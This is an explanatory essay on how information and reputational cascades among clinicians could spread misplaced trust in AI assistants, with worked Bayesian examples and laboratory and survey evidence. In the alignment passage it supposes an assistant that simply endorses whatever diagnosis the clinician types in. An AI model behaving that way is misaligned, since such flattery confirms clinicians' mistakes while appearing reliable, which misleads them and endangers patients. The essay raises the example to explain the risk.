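# How reputation cascades in professional communities could spread misplaced trust in AI systems

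## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to spread by reputation?

Professionals rarely have time to test every tool they use, so they rely heavily on colleagues' opinions. Doctors, lawyers and engineers now do this with artificial intelligence (AI) assistants, programs that answer questions, read images or draft documents. A system's reputation is what a community generally believes about its quality or its developer's. That belief can be more accurate than any one user's opinion if it draws on many people's separate experience. But if most people adopted the tool because others had, the belief may rest on very little experience, and a mistaken opinion can then spread as easily as a sound one. Economists have modelled this process, which they call a cascade, since the early 1990s.

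Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where practitioners often decide about AI without formal guidance. In the UK survey *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, a quarter of 1,005 family doctors reported using generative AI in their clinical work. About 95% had received no training in it, and 85% said their employer had neither encouraged nor discouraged its use. A doctor in that position has little to go on except her own limited testing and what her colleagues do and say.

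### What a newcomer can learn from colleagues

Suppose a company offers the 30 clinicians in a hospital department an AI assistant that answers clinical questions and suggests treatments. The hospital lets each clinician choose whether to use it, and they decide one after another over several months. Anyone can first try the assistant on a few cases. The result is that clinician's private signal, meaning evidence they hold independently of the others. By the time the eleventh clinician decides, the first ten have all adopted the assistant.

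She can see that her colleagues use it. This is the easiest thing to learn but the hardest to interpret, because ten users may each have tested it themselves, or one may have tested it and the other nine followed.

Hearing a colleague praise an AI assistant influences a doctor more than seeing the colleague use it. But a colleague who calls the assistant excellent may mean that it is easy to use or saves her twenty minutes a day, not that its answers are right. *How physicians embrace AI* found that physicians' trust in AI depended more on how easy they found it to use than on any other factor it compared, and that they also took account of their colleagues' attitudes. Among the UK family doctors who used generative AI, 71% said it reduced their workload.

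Or the newcomer can ask what her colleagues found when they checked the assistant's answers. Someone who compared twenty answers with the clinical guidelines and found two wrong can tell her something about how often it makes mistakes. Checking takes time, though, so few of her colleagues may have done it.

Learning from colleagues' results and seeing what they do can affect a group very differently. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 professionals who repeatedly chose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. When they learned from one another's results, their levels of trust converged, but their average overreliance on the AI hardly changed. Biswas then assumed that seeing neighbours accept answers unchecked makes doing the same more attractive. As this effect increased from zero to its highest setting,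 the rate of checking fell from 29% to 0.2%. These numbers follow from the model's rules, and Biswas offers them as hypotheses for field experiments.

A real clinic resembles the invented department. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 of the 31 eligible doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had introduced an AI system to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One doctor spoke of a "herd effect" and said she would probably avoid the tool if many colleagues did. Another found it more credible, and wanted to use it more, if the rest of the team thought it useful. A third recalled hearing that the system had caught a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and that the patient had then received care. That story reports an outcome, but it is a single success with no count of the failures.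 The interviews show that doctors notice their colleagues' influence, but not how many would have decided differently without it.

### Cascades and contagion

In an information cascade, each person follows earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so later choices add no information. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) say that a cascade occurs if an individual's action does not depend on their private signal.

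Suppose the eleventh clinician in the department tries the assistant on five cases and gets two poor answers. She reasons that the ten colleagues who already use it are unlikely to all be wrong, so she puts the poor answers down to bad luck and adopts it. The twelfth clinician sees eleven users but doesn't know about the two poor answers. If he reasons as she did, he adopts it too, and so does everyone after him. The department ends up with 30 users, but the evidence behind their trust still comes from the first ten at most.

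No one in this story has been careless. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, stress that joining an information cascade is not irrational, since people who know little can gain from what others know. On their account, a cascade can be wrong because most people have little reliable information of their own. They add that a cascade can be local, so the department could be in one while the ward upstairs is not.

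Kuran and Sunstein distinguish information cascades from reputational cascades, in which people voice or act on a view to keep others' good opinion, whatever they privately believe. Suppose the head of the department has championed the assistant. A clinician who thinks poorly of it praises it at the weekly meeting anyway, and the next speaker, after hearing two senior people praise it, does the same. Unlike a clinician in an information cascade, who wants to know whether the assistant is any good, the clinician at the meeting may already have decided and is thinking about how she will look. Kuran and Sunstein regard pure cases of either kind as exceptional. Praise given for the sake of appearances looks like evidence to the next person, and even listeners who suspect some pretence may not discount it enough.

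"Reputation cascade" can refer to people inferring a tool's quality from its popularity, or to people going along with the prevailing opinion to protect their own reputations. Both can leave a department publicly agreed on an opinion that few of its members have tested, but they need different remedies. Better information helps clinicians who are unsure, while those who are afraid to speak need a safe way to disagree.

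Social contagion is a wider term than either. It means adoption caused by other people's adoption, rather than by shared circumstances, similar tastes or marketing. If fifteen clinicians start using the assistant in the same week because the hospital has just built it into the patient record system, that isn't contagion. If a clinician starts because a friend showed her how well it handled a difficult case, and she then confirms this on her own cases, that is contagion but not a cascade, because she still took her own evidence into account.

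### Trust, reliance and what they are about

Trust is a belief about how good a system is, and reliance is acting on its output. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See similarly treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and point out that other factors affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system and still leave it off because they lack time to engage it.

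People can also rely on an AI system without trusting it much. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts such as teaching assistants more than AI systems, yet relied more on the AI because it was available at all hours and spared them the embarrassment of asking a person. A rising number of users in the department might likewise reflect convenience while trust stays low, so even universal adoption would not show that people think highly of the tool.

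Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They found 22 experiments that measured these errors objectively, 20 of them with novices, so direct measurements on working professionals are scarce.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well the system performs on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust. In one of their examples, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also consider how specific a person's trust is, meaning whether it distinguishes between a system's different functions. They list reputation and gossip among the influences on trust, but reputation seems likely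 to convey these distinctions poorly. A children's doctor may need to know that an assistant is good on drug interactions and poor on doses for children, but that is harder to pass on intact than the simpler claim that the assistant is good.

The trust here concerns a system's reliability, which is how often its output is correct and safe to act on in a given use. One measure of the Singapore X-ray system's reliability is the share of abnormal films it flags, which was 93.2% at the setting the clinic chose.

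Alignment is whether a system pursues what its users and developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Suppose the department wants the assistant to give an independent second opinion, but the assistant tends to endorse whatever diagnosis the clinician types in. If the clinicians are right in 90 cases out of 100, the assistant will be right in about 90 as well, and a colleague can truthfully report that it is "right nine times out of ten." But it will confirm the clinicians' mistakes in the other ten, which are the cases a second opinion is meant to catch. Ordinary praise would not reveal that the assistant is poorly aligned.

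### Evaluation and lock-in

An evaluation tests a system against a standard fixed in advance, such as a graded question set or a randomized trial. Unlike with a colleague's experience, someone decides beforehand which cases to include and what counts as an error, so failures are counted along with successes. One of the Singapore doctors wanted an evaluation before she would trust the X-ray system. She asked about its sensitivity and specificity, and "what's the gold standard we are comparing against?"

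The clinic had some of the answers. The X-ray system gives each film a score and flags it as abnormal above a threshold. Before the launch, the clinic's team had tested different thresholds and lowered the default from 0.15 to 0.10 to miss fewer abnormal films. Kuang and colleagues report that at that setting the system flagged 93.2% of abnormal films and correctly passed 71.7% of normal ones, so it missed about 7 in every 100 abnormal films and raised a false alarm on about 28 in every 100 normal ones. The pneumothorax story is consistent with those figures, but it would be equally consistent with a system that missed half of all abnormal films.

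An evaluation can arrive after a community has made up its mind. Lock-in occurs when a community keeps to a choice despite evidence that would have led it to choose differently at the start. Suppose a trial published in the assistant's second year shows that it often gets doses wrong. Most of the 30 clinicians would have declined the assistant if they had known this at the start. But the hospital now has a contract, the note templates depend on the assistant, and the junior staff have never worked without it, so the department keeps using it.

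Bikhchandani and colleagues argued in 1992 that information cascades are fragile. People in a cascade have settled on a choice from very little information, so a small amount of new public evidence can overturn it. They contrasted this with conformity that rests on penalties for deviants, the practical benefits of everyone making the same choice, or a wish to conform, which withstands small shocks and grows sturdier the longer it lasts. If a mistaken reputation survives a clear and well-publicised test, something besides copying is probably sustaining it.

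### Popularity, cascades and misplaced trust

If all 30 clinicians end up using the assistant, that alone is not evidence of a cascade, because people may adopt a good tool for good reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later review of the theory, distinguishes a cascade, in which a person ignores a private signal, from many people in a row simply acting alike. It also notes that if everyone could see everyone else's signals, the group would still converge on one choice, and with enough people that choice would almost certainly be correct. A department that pools its evidence perfectly can therefore have the same usage figures as one that copies blindly.

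Distinguishing an informational cascade from herd behavior requires knowing what people believed when they acted. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, did this by eliciting subjects' beliefs during the experiment, using techniques they describe as available only in the laboratory. A hospital's log of who opened the AI assistant doesn't record those beliefs.

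Clinicians seem to think that formal endorsement sways them more than a colleague's example. Bouali, Domart and colleagues (2026) surveyed 756 professionals for *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, and 60% made their adoption of AI conditional on endorsement in guidelines, while 25% made it conditional on successful use by peers. (A table in the paper lists 84.6% as willing to adopt "if colleagues succeed", but that is almost exactly the sum of the two shares and probably pools them.) The survey gives some reason to doubt that clinicians mainly copy each other, but it does not rule out imitation, because people may misjudge what sways them.

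A cascade of misplaced trust requires that people discount their own evidence and that the belief they come to share is wrong. Either condition can hold without the other.

| | The shared belief is right | The shared belief is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinicians act on their own evidence** | A good tool spreads on its merits | Everyone's evidence misleads in the same way |
| **Clinicians discount their own evidence** | A cascade settles on a good tool | A cascade of misplaced trust |

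The top right-hand case is easy to mistake for a cascade. If the company lets all 30 clinicians try the assistant only on easy demonstration cases, each may form an independent opinion, and all 30 will be too favourable. Encouraging them to think independently would not help, because they already have. They need to try the assistant on harder cases. The bottom left-hand case does no immediate harm, but the department has been lucky and would have little warning if an update made the assistant worse.

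The two conditions also require different evidence. To show that people discounted their own evidence, a researcher would need to find clinicians who had seen the assistant fail, or doubted it for another reason, and followed their colleagues anyway. Showing that the belief was wrong would require an evaluation that doesn't depend on the assistant's reputation. No study has yet shown both together for an AI system in a professional community.

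## How can careful professionals all copy the same mistake?

The eleventh clinician in the imagined department discounted two poor answers because ten colleagues already used the assistant. Whether that was wise depends on how much evidence those ten users provide. In the model that Bikhchandani and colleagues published in 1992, ten adoptions in a row may reflect only two people's trials, yet following them can still be sensible. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a similar result the same year.

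### Deciding one after another

In this simplified model of the department, the assistant is either good enough to use or not, and the two are equally likely at the outset. Clinicians decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each first runs a private trial, which gives the right verdict with probability *q*. This probability is above one half and the same for everyone, and one clinician's result doesn't influence another's. Clinicians can see what earlier colleagues chose but not their trial results. They all want to choose correctly, gain nothing from agreeing with each other, and know that their colleagues reason the same way.

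Suppose Maya decides first, Tom second and Ruth third. Maya has only her own trial to go on, so she adopts the assistant if it did well and declines if it did badly. Tom can work out her result from her choice. If she adopted and his own trial also went well, he adopts. If his went badly, the two results cancel out and he is back at even odds. The simplest rule for such ties is that Tom follows his own trial, in which case Ruth can work out his result from his choice too.

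Ruth is the first who may have reason to ignore her own trial. Suppose Maya and Tom both adopted, and Ruth's trial went badly. She knows of two good results and one bad one, all equally reliable, so she should adopt. She would also have adopted if her trial had gone well, so the fourth clinician learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. He adopts regardless of how his own trial went, and so do the remaining 26.

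Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on Ruth's reasoning. A good result is *q*/(1 − *q*) times as likely from a good assistant as from a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the assistant is good by that factor. A bad result divides them by the same factor. If trials are right 70% of the time, the factor is 7/3:

- Before anyone decides, the odds are 1 to 1.
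- After Maya and Tom adopt, they are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, which is a probability of 84%.
- After Ruth's bad trial, they are 7 to 3, or 70%.

So Ruth should adopt. The same holds for any *q* above one half, because her bad result cancels only one of the two good ones.

In the 1992 paper, people toss a coin when the evidence is tied. Tom's adoption is then weaker evidence, since he may have adopted on a coin toss after a bad trial. Once Maya has adopted, Tom adopts with probability 0.85 if the assistant is good and 0.65 if it is bad, so his adoption multiplies the odds that it is good by 1.3 instead of 2.3. After her own bad trial, Ruth now puts the chance that the assistant is good at about 57%, which is narrowly enough for her to adopt.

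### How often the whole department is wrong

Under the rule that people follow their own trial in a tie, the clinicians can be taken in pairs. With *q* at 0.7, both members of a pair get the right result with probability 0.49 and both get the wrong one with probability 0.09. Otherwise their choices cancel out, and the next pair starts afresh. The first pair to agree starts a cascade, so the chance that it is a wrong one is

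(1 − *q*)² / (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²) = 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%.

Coin tosses make a wrong cascade more likely. The first member of a pair chooses wrongly with probability 0.3, and the second then does the same with probability 0.65, so both are wrong with probability 0.195. Both are right with probability 0.595. When the two agree, the chance that they have started a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25%.

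| How the choice is made, if each trial is right 70% of the time | Chance that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| One clinician follows her own trial | 30% |
| A cascade forms, and tied clinicians toss a coin | 25% |
| A cascade forms, and tied clinicians follow their own trial | 16% |
| 25 clinicians run independent trials and take a majority vote | under 2% |

The vote does so much better because it uses all 25 results, while a cascade uses only three or four on average, even under the more favourable rule for ties. By the time ten people have chosen, there is about a 99% chance that a cascade has begun. If the department had 300 clinicians instead of 30, a majority vote would almost always be right, but the cascade would still be wrong 16% of the time.

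The order of the trials also matters. Suppose the assistant is bad, and 21 of the 30 clinicians would discover this in a trial. If Maya and Tom, who go first, are among the other nine, all 30 adopt it, but if two of the 21 had gone first, all 30 would have declined it.

Ruth could have prevented this by acting on her bad trial, because the clinicians after her would then have learned of it. But that would have meant choosing an option she had good reason to think was wrong. People choose what is best for themselves without considering what their choice could teach others, which economists call an information externality.

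Copying roughly halves each later clinician's risk of choosing wrongly, which would be 30% if she decided alone. On average about five of the 30 choose wrongly, compared with nine if they all relied on their own trials. But in a cascade, clinicians tend to be wrong at the same time, which leaves hardly anyone to disagree. If nine were wrong independently, 21 colleagues would disagree with them, and somebody might ask why.

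### What would let the evidence through

Colleagues who see only whether a clinician adopted the assistant learn little about how the trial went. If clinicians chose what share of their cases to give the assistant, and raised that share with their confidence, each choice would reveal exactly what they believed, and the group would eventually learn the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues caution in their later review that adding just a few options can backfire, because people may settle too early on an attractive middle course. For example, a department might make a habit of "use it, but check the answers" before anyone had compared results.

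In Banerjee's model, people can all make the same mistake even though they have endless options. They choose a point on a line, and only the correct point earns a reward. Some people have no information, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they can't tell which. Because a near miss earns nothing, nobody has a reason to compromise between their own tip and the crowd's choice, so the early choosers can lead everyone to the wrong point. A hospital that must pick one product from dozens is in a similar position.

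Very strong private evidence offers better protection. In the example with *q* at 0.7, a clinician whose own trial has more than an 84% chance of being right should follow it against any number of adopters. The economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that a group can stay wrong for good if private signals are bounded, meaning there is a limit to how convincing one person's evidence can be. If signals are unbounded, the group eventually settles on the right choice. However many people have adopted, somebody will sooner or later have evidence strong enough to go against them, and her colleagues will realise that she had a very good reason.

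This guarantee applies to the long run, and learning can be very slow before then. Busy clinicians also don't usually gather evidence that strong. For example, an assistant that errs once in 100 answers is only about 1.2 times as likely to get five answers in a row right as one that errs once in 20.

### Why a cascade should be easy to overturn

A clinician who joins a cascade and reasons correctly is not very confident that the assistant is good. Whether she sees two users or two hundred, she knows that the early choices amount to two good trials, so she puts the chance at 84% before considering her own trial.

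This is why the model's cascades are fragile. Suppose the hospital publishes a test that is no more accurate than a single clinician's trial, and the assistant does badly. The odds in the assistant's favor fall from 49:9 to 7:3. If the next clinician's own trial also goes badly, the odds become even, so she follows her own result and declines. One modest public test has made private trials affect decisions again. A bad result from a test that was right more than about 93% of the time would reverse the cascade, because it would outweigh both the early adoptions and a good trial of her own.

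People in the model choose only once, so the new test changes what newcomers do. It would change what existing users do only if they were willing to reconsider. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a possible example of this fragility in the rise and fall of surgical fashions among physicians who relied on their colleagues' practices.

### Do people behave this way in experiments?

*Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, 1997) describes the first laboratory test. One urn held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light, so a single draw indicated the right urn two times in three. The experimenters picked an urn at random, and six participants took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it was. Each participant heard the earlier guesses but saw only their own ball, and earned money for a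 correct guess. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one possible.

People can produce this pattern without reasoning as Ruth did, so it is weaker support for the model than it seemed. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether participants were applying Bayes' rule and found little sign of it. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

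*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments, with about 30,000 decisions, and its results suggest that people copy others too little. When participants would have earned more, on average, by following others against their own signal, they usually stuck with their own signal. The average participant gave it up only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

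Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, confirmed the bias but found it smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had told participants the true figures. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues used the true figures and a slightly different set of 30,683 decisions. They found that participants followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what they could have in those situations. When participants should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time.

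These results suggest that less evidence is wasted than the model predicts. Someone who stubbornly acts on her own bad trial may end up worse off, but her choice lets everyone after her know that the trial went badly. If clinicians are like the participants, cascades among them should start later than in the model and rest on more evidence. But stubbornness also leads people to ignore colleagues who know more. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) reports network experiments in which participants imitated better-informed neighbours too little.

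### When the best-informed person gives way

Most of the pooled experiments reveal little about what happens when one person has much better evidence than the rest. March and Ziegelmeyer tested this directly in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (2018). Seven participants guessed in public, each with a private signal that was right 67% of the time. Others watched and then guessed in private. Some of these observers had signals that were right only 57% of the time, and others had signals that were right 86% of the time.

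A run of public guesses never provided more evidence than about two signals, or odds of 4 to 1. The best signals gave odds of 6 to 1, so an observer who held one should always have followed it. But when the guesses against her signal outnumbered those for it by four or more, the average observer with such a signal went with the majority. Observers with the best signals would have done better without seeing the other guesses. Those with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake and followed their own signals too often.

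The people who defer to the group here are the ones whose evidence could correct it. In the department, this would be a clinician who has carefully checked a hundred answers and found too many errors, but adopts the assistant because twelve colleagues use it. The clinician who tried two questions, meanwhile, may be too sure of her own impression. March, Krügel and Ziegelmeyer (2012), in *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?*, found that participants lost far more by following others when they shouldn't than by relying too much on their own signals.

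Cascades were also less fragile in the laboratory than theory predicts. *Fragility of Information Cascades* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which well-informed participants watched less-informed ones form cascades. In theory, the well-informed participants should always follow their own signals. When those signals contradicted the cascade, they broke it only a third of the time, and only 15% of the time after five or more identical guesses. Participants' stated beliefs help to explain why, because they became more confident with each further guess, although later guesses in a cascade add no information in the model. A cascade among real people may therefore become harder to break as it grows. A department with 25 users of an AI system could be harder to dissuade from trusting it than one with three, even if both have the same evidence.

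### Counting the same evidence twice

This confidence grows partly because people treat each choice as new evidence, even when it merely repeats an earlier one. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2015), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, measured this mistake with 168 students and a task that needed only arithmetic. Each student received a private number and saw earlier students' entries. Students earned more the closer their entry was to the sum of their own private number and those of all earlier students.

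When students moved one at a time, the right method was to add their own number to the previous entry, which already included all the earlier numbers. About 75% did this. Most of the others counted some earlier numbers more than once, but this did only mild harm. Students earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else.

When four students moved at once, the results were much worse. Each student in the second group correctly added the first group's four entries to their own number, so all four of their entries included the same first four numbers. A student in the third group had to add up the second group's entries and subtract three times the first group's total. About 35% of the third group's entries involved some such subtraction, but many students simply added everything up. The totals became far too extreme, and on average participants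 would have earned more by ignoring one another.

Hospital colleagues probably resemble the groups of four more than the single file. If four clinicians adopt the assistant in March after watching the same two early users, a newcomer in April sees six adopters and may well count six independent opinions, although the last four could all rest on the first two. The experiment's task, adding numbers, is artificial, and Eyster and colleagues acknowledge that people may handle repetition better or worse in more natural settings.

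Seeing what others do can also help, even when it provides no new information. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 606 participants, most of them in groups of eight. An urn held six balls of one colour and four of another, and participants guessed the majority colour in each of 20 rounds. They drew a new ball after every guess. Some saw only their own draws, some also saw the others' guesses, some saw everyone's draws, and some saw everyone's draws and guesses.

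Participants who saw both everyone's draws and other people's guesses were correct about 5% more often than those who saw only the draws, even though the guesses added no new evidence. They relied on the guesses mainly when the draws were nearly balanced and the count was hard to judge, so they benefited from other people's better counting. Copying did not hide any evidence, because everyone could still see all the draws.

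Participants who saw one another's guesses but not draws did better than those who worked alone and worse than those who saw all the draws. Agranov and colleagues also compared groups of four with groups of eight. Participants in the larger groups were right about 10% more often when both draws and guesses were public, but learned no faster when they saw only guesses. Unlike the clinicians in the 1992 model, these participants kept receiving new evidence and could change their minds, yet being in a larger group still helped only when they could see one another's evidence.

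## Does talking to colleagues correct what copying gets wrong?

In the sequential model, Ruth adopts the assistant because Maya and Tom did, without asking either of them how it has worked out. Real colleagues do ask, and a few honest answers can lead a whole community to the better tool, even after a bad start. Whether this happens depends on whom people ask and where the answers come from.

### When a few conversations are enough

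Suppose a hospital has two AI assistants, A and B, and A is better. Each new clinician asks two randomly chosen members of the previous year's intake which assistant they use and how well it works. If both use the same one, she chooses it too. If they use different ones, she picks the one with the better report, which is A only 70% of the time because experiences vary.

Say that 40% of the first intake use A. A newcomer has a 16% chance of asking two A users and a 48% chance of asking one user of each, so the share of newcomers who choose A is

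0.16 + 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.496, or about 50%.

The share using A rises to 60%, 69% and 78% in the next three intakes, and eventually almost everyone uses it. Word of mouth has overturned the majority that favored the worse tool, although nobody heard more than two reports.

Ellison and Fudenberg (1995), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Social Learning*, analysed simple rules of this kind and found that communities tended to settle on the better option when each person asked only a few others. Asking more people can hurt because the rule ignores popularity, so one lucky B user can outweigh several contented A users. Suppose only 2% of clinicians still use B. A newcomer who asks two people has about a 4% chance of meeting a B user. If that user sounds more satisfied than the A user 30% of the time, 1.2% of newcomers choose B, and B dies out. A newcomer who asks five people has nearly a 10% chance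 of meeting a B user. If a lone B user still sounds more satisfied than the average A user 30% of the time, 2.9% choose B, and it spreads again.

People who take popularity into account can benefit from asking more colleagues. Banerjee and Fudenberg (2004), in *Word-of-mouth learning*, assumed that newcomers weigh both popularity and reports by Bayes' rule. They proved that everyone ends up making the same choice if:

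- the people a newcomer asks are a representative sample of the whole population;
- each newcomer asks at least two people;
- the reports contain at least some information about quality.

Banerjee and Fudenberg needed stronger assumptions to guarantee that everyone makes the right choice. Some reports must be convincing enough to overturn a newcomer's initial preference. Newcomers must also know how popular A would have been at the start if it were the better tool and if it were the worse one, which few clinicians would know about an AI assistant.

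In the proof, a newcomer who copies the first person she asks will do as well, on average, as the existing users. If she can get any other useful information, she will do better than they did, so each intake improves on the last.

This improvement can stop if each newcomer asks only one person. If one report is too weak to change anyone's mind, every newcomer copies the person she asked, and the shares of A and B never change. A newcomer who asks two people sometimes finds one user of each, and then she has to consider their reports. Banerjee and Fudenberg stress that people need separate samples for this to work. If all 30 clinicians in a department consult the same two enthusiasts, none of them hears the mixed answers that would make them reconsider.

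### Nobody can report on a tool that nobody uses

A community can settle on the worse option even if everyone hears about every outcome. *Taking the road less traveled by* (Cao, Han and Hirshleifer, 2011) added reports of outcomes to the sequential model and found that wrong cascades still formed and could last forever.

*Taking the Road Less Traveled* (Cao and Hirshleifer, 2002), an earlier version of their paper, contains an example that fits the two assistants well. Each assistant is equally likely to be sound or poor. A gives a good result 80% of the time if it is sound and 20% if it is poor. For B, the figures are 70% and 30%. Before choosing, each clinician privately tries both. Her trial of A has an 80% chance of correctly showing whether it is sound, and her trial of B has a 60% chance. After choosing, she tells everyone whether her result was good.

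Suppose both assistants are sound, so A is better. The first clinician has an unlucky trial of A, chooses B and gets a good result. The second clinician has a good trial of A and a bad trial of B. Her good trial of A only cancels the first clinician's bad one, which leaves A at even odds of being sound. The first clinician's good result with B outweighs her bad trial of B, which is less reliable evidence. She therefore chooses B. She is in a cascade, because she would have chosen B whatever her trials had shown.

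From then on, all the reports are about B. A run of bad results could send someone back to A, but B usually does well. The chance that its good results stay ahead of its bad ones forever is 4 in 7. Multiplying this by the chance of the unlucky trial (20%) and of the first good result (70%) gives 8%. So in at least 8% of cases, the department never discovers that A is better, even though its members share everything they learn about B.

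This mistake is milder than trusting a dangerous tool. If B were poor, bad results would accumulate and eventually end the cascade. Talking about outcomes therefore protects better against the wide use of a bad tool than against the neglect of a good one, provided that users can recognise bad results.

Colleagues can also discuss their trials before anyone knows the outcomes. Cao and Hirshleifer considered a version of the sequential model in which each person sees all earlier choices and also hears how the previous person's trial went. After Maya and Tom adopt, the cascade can break if Ruth and the fourth clinician both have bad trials, because the fourth clinician knows about both. Otherwise, the cascade becomes permanent. With trials that are right 70% of the time, the chance of ending up in a wrong cascade falls from 16% to about 9%. This is still far higher than the chance that a majority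 vote of 25 clinicians would be wrong.

If everyone passed on everything they had heard, no evidence would be lost. But Cao and Hirshleifer showed that people eventually stop asking, even when asking takes very little time or effort. Once the earlier choices strongly favour the assistant, a newcomer has little to gain from a long conversation about the reasons for them. If she skips it, the people who would later have learned from her lose much more than she does, but she has no reason to consider them.

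More information can even make decisions worse on average. Early good news about one option may lead people to stop acting on their own trials sooner, leaving later people with less evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a related model of online reviews in which more accurate reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because a favourable review discourages people from trying the alternative.

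### How one opinion comes to count as three

Those models assume that people know where their information comes from, but in a busy hospital they often don't. Suppose Sam tries the assistant, gets a good result and recommends it to three colleagues. None of them tests it, but each tells Ruth, whose own trial went badly, that it is good.

With trials that are right 70% of the time, each result again shifts the odds by a factor of 7/3. Ruth has really heard about one good trial, which her own bad one cancels, so she should be at even odds. But if she takes her three colleagues' opinions as three separate trials, her odds become

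(7/3)³ ÷ (7/3) = 49/9, or a probability of 84%.

None of the three has lied or exaggerated. Each has only left out the words "according to Sam".

The statistician Morris DeGroot published a standard model of this mistake in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate, such as the percentage of the assistant's answers that are correct. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including their own. If *T* is the table of weights and *p*(*t*) is the list of estimates after round *t*, then *p*(*t*) = *T* *p*(*t* − 1). People keep the same weights throughout, so they never allow for having heard the same information before. Under mild conditions, they all converge on the same weighted average of their starting estimates. A person's weight in that average is their influence.

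In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) asked when this careless method still leads to the truth. They assumed that each starting estimate is the truth plus independent random error. Under that assumption, the group's consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero.

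In a hypothetical department of 30, one champion of the assistant talks with all 29 colleagues, who talk only with her. Everyone averages their own estimate with those of the people they talk with, weighting each equally. A person's influence is then proportional to the number of estimates they average, which is 30 for the champion and 2 for each colleague, so her share is 30/88, or 34%. If she thinks the assistant is right 95% of the time and her colleagues' estimates average 80%, the department settles on about 85%. If all 30 talked with one another, they would settle on 80.5%.

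Adding more clinicians to the champion's circle barely reduces her influence, which is still 33% with 300 people arranged in the same way. Golub and Jackson show that small groups can cause the same problem if everyone pays them some attention, even indirectly. They also found that how quickly people agree is unrelated to whether they are right, so rapid agreement about a tool is no reason for extra confidence.

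When people decide one after another, the early ones easily acquire too much influence. *Network structure and naive sequential learning* (2020) studies people who treat their predecessors' choices as independent evidence. Among such people, someone has disproportionate influence whenever nearly everyone observes more than one neighbour. Real people are not quite so naive. In the experiment by Eyster and colleagues, most students handled simple repetition correctly and struggled mainly when several people had drawn on the same sources at once. Sam faces this harder case, because all three of Sam's colleagues talk to Ruth.

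### Only users have something to report

Independent, honest reports can still mislead if they come from unrepresentative people. Suppose 12 of the 30 clinicians mostly ask routine questions, which the assistant answers well. The other 18 treat complicated patients, for whom it often fails. Most clinicians can guess which group they are in, so the 12 adopt it and the 18 do not. A newcomer who asks users about it hears almost nothing but praise, though it would work well for fewer than half of her colleagues.

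Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from Reviews*, call this a selection effect. In their model, customers know some of their own tastes before they buy, and their reviews depend on those tastes as well as the product's quality. If a product has a bad reputation, only people especially inclined to like it will buy it, so their reviews may be too favorable. The reviewers draw on their own experience, so this is not a cascade, but readers still have to work out how much of the praise reflects the product and how much reflects the reviewers' tastes.

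In the model, a reader who sees the full history, including the people who decided not to buy, can correct for this because she can work out what each customer knew and who would have bought the product at that point. Acemoglu and colleagues found that readers who see only a summary, such as the share of favourable reviews, can still learn the truth, but only under more restrictive conditions. "Everyone who uses it likes it" is such a summary. To interpret it, a newcomer would need to know how many people tried the assistant and gave up, and how many never wanted it.

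People who decline to adopt a product are easy to overlook. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss a model in which people see how many others have adopted a product but not how many have declined it, and do not know their own place in the queue. In a large population, a cascade of adoption is then almost certain, whether or not the product is good. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck tested a similar situation in the laboratory. Participants invested against their own signals less often than the theory predicts. Some also refused to invest when their signals favored it, which should never happen under the theory. Hidden refusals may therefore bias real people less than they bias the model's perfect reasoners.

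Some users are also more eager to talk than others, which can help if the satisfied ones talk more. Banerjee and Fudenberg showed that when newcomers hear disproportionately from users of the better option, the community reaches the right choice from any starting point. But this requires satisfaction to track quality, and clinicians may be pleased with an assistant mainly because it saves time.

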